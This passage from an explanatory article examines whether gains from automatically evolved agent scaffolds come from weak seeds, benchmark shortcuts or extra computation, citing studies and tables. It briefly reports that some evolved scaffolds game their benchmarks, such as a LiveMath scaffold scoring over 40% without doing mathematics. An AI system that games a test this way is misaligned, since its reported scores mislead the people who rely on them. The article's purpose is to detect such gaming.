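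The same Polyglot scaffold did raise scores on two other benchmarks with Qwen still as the solving model. The score rose from 16.7% to 26.7% on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks (a gain of six tasks) and from 41.7% to 55.0% on 60 SWE-bench Multilingual tasks (a gain of eight). These gains make it less likely that the scaffold relies on a shortcut specific to Polyglot, but they don't show that it works with another model.

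A team can also look for shortcuts with less compute by counting the model calls per task, or by replacing the model's replies with random text and measuring how far the score falls. A scaffold that still scores well with random replies contains the answers, or at least most of the procedure for finding them. These checks would immediately expose the ALFWorld scaffold, and would show that Meta-Harness's LiveMath scaffold gets more than 40% of the test questions right without doing any mathematics.

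### Extra computation

Almost any model does better when it gets several attempts at a task and a reasonable way to choose between them. A scaffold whose only improvement is to retry will therefore transfer well to other models. The gain is real, but developers could have got it without a search by running the seed agent several times and choosing between the results.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang et al.) compared harness evolution with simpler methods. Each method got five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Parallel sampling runs the seed five times independently, while sequential refinement lets each attempt build on the previous one. Harness evolution, here a version of AHE, uses the attempts to revise one shared scaffold over five rounds. Per-task evolution, which the paper calls harness scaling, revises the scaffold separately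 for each task.

These are average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, in percent. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts solves it:

| Method | No test feedback | With test feedback, pass@1 | With test feedback, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
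| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Per-task evolution | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

With test feedback, parallel sampling scored 82.0% and harness evolution 69.7%, but this comparison overstates parallel sampling's advantage. The benchmark's tests pick the best of parallel sampling's five attempts, while harness evolution's score involves no such selection. When both methods get five attempts, the gap shrinks from 12.3 points to 3.0.

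The column without test feedback is closer to ordinary use, where nobody has the hidden tests. In that column, letting the model choose among its five parallel attempts gained 4.1 points over a single attempt, while the evolved scaffold lost 0.8 points. GPT-5.4 did worst, falling from 75.3% to 69.7%.

On unseen tasks, Wang and colleagues' evolved scaffolds had no average gain (+1.2 points for Opus 4.6, 0.0 for GPT-5.4 and −1.4 for GPT-5.4 mini). If the gain had lasted, defenders of scaffold evolution could reasonably object that the budgets aren't really equal, because the search is run only once and the evolved scaffold then needs one attempt per task, whereas parallel sampling needs five every time.

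The study also tested a reduced version of AHE, which ran for five rounds instead of ten and without the component that looks for existing scaffolds elsewhere. A longer search might do better. Wang and colleagues also suggest that scaffold evolution has little room to improve results on Terminal-Bench, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks current models can solve.

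Extra computation could also explain part of MGM's transfer. Its best Polyglot scaffold runs the tests after writing a solution and makes up to five repair attempts, and its SWE-bench scaffold can add rounds of revision. Liu and colleagues found that MGM's and HGM's search steps used similar numbers of tokens. This suggests that MGM's lead over HGM isn't only due to extra computation, but the comparison doesn't include the seed scaffold.

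The effect can be large on CREATE, which rewards a model for giving many good and varied answers. Meta-Harness evolved a scaffold for it that makes 20 model calls per question. When Ding and colleagues gave the seed scaffold the same budget, it recovered 49% of the gain with Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat the evolved scaffold with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

### Gains that survived a matched budget

Extra attempts can't explain every gain. In *TTHE*, running the seed scaffold ten times and taking a vote raised the BIRD score from 12% to 16%, while evolution raised it to 50%. Ten is also the maximum number of times the method runs a scaffold on each question. The comparison isn't exact, because it doesn't count the work of writing and judging the edits, and one run of an evolved scaffold can involve up to six tries at a query. But voting among similar wrong answers clearly doesn't have the same effect as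 checking queries against the database.

Wang and colleagues also found clear gains on long games. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in unfamiliar visual games without telling it the rules, and scores how efficiently it completes them compared with humans. They ran 25 games with a budget of 2,000 actions. They started from VISTA, a well-engineered scaffold for such games, with its evolving memory switched off:

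| Model | Fixed scaffold | Evolving memory only | Evolving the full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

Some of the agents' new tools did things that more attempts with the old scaffold might never have done. One tool compares successive game frames to show what an action changed. On one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100, which accounts for 3.5 points of its 17.1-point average gain. The budget limits game actions but not the tokens spent writing tools, so the evolving agents may still have used more computation.

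On five games and simulators from EdgeBench, all methods had the same 12 hours. The average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. The starting scaffolds were Claude Code and Codex, so a weak starting scaffold probably doesn't explain the gains.

The results from these games are good evidence that changing a scaffold can help more than repeating attempts. They don't show transfer, because each agent evolved its scaffold separately for each game while playing it, and nobody tried the evolved scaffolds on another game or model.

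### Giving the seed the same budget

To check for extra computation in a transfer test, the team first measures how many tokens the seed and the evolved scaffold use per task on the target model. Figures from the source model can't replace these measurements, because a retry loop runs longer on a model that fails more often. If the evolved scaffold uses three times as many tokens as the seed, the seed gets three attempts at each task. The gain at equal token use is the evolved scaffold's score minus the score of the seed's three combined attempts.

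The team needs a fair way to combine the seed's attempts. If the benchmark's hidden tests are used to pick the best attempt, the seed gets help that the evolved scaffold doesn't have. The team should instead use a vote, the model's own judgement, or tests that the evolved scaffold can also see. When the seed can't match the evolved scaffold's budget exactly, it is best to report the two nearest budgets. On CREATE, for example, AHE's scaffold averaged 2.46 calls per question, and Ding and colleagues compared it with three calls from the seed, which slightly favours the seed.

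The formula from *Harness-Delta Attribution* also works for transfer gains if the team runs all four scaffolds on the target model. It then shows how much of the transferred gain comes from known shortcuts and how much from computation. It still can't detect a weak seed, because both T and G start from the seed's performance. No single test covers all three explanations:

| Test on the target model | Weak seed | Benchmark shortcut | Extra computation |
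|---|---|---|---|
| Seed against evolved scaffold, same tasks | No | No | No |
| Add a competent standard scaffold | Yes | No | Only if it costs about as much |
| New tasks from the same benchmark | No | Only shortcuts that the new tasks lack | No |
| New tasks from a different benchmark | No | Yes, unless the benchmarks share the flaw | No |
| Disable known shortcuts | No | Only the ones found | No |
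| Give the seed the evolved scaffold's budget | No | No | Yes |
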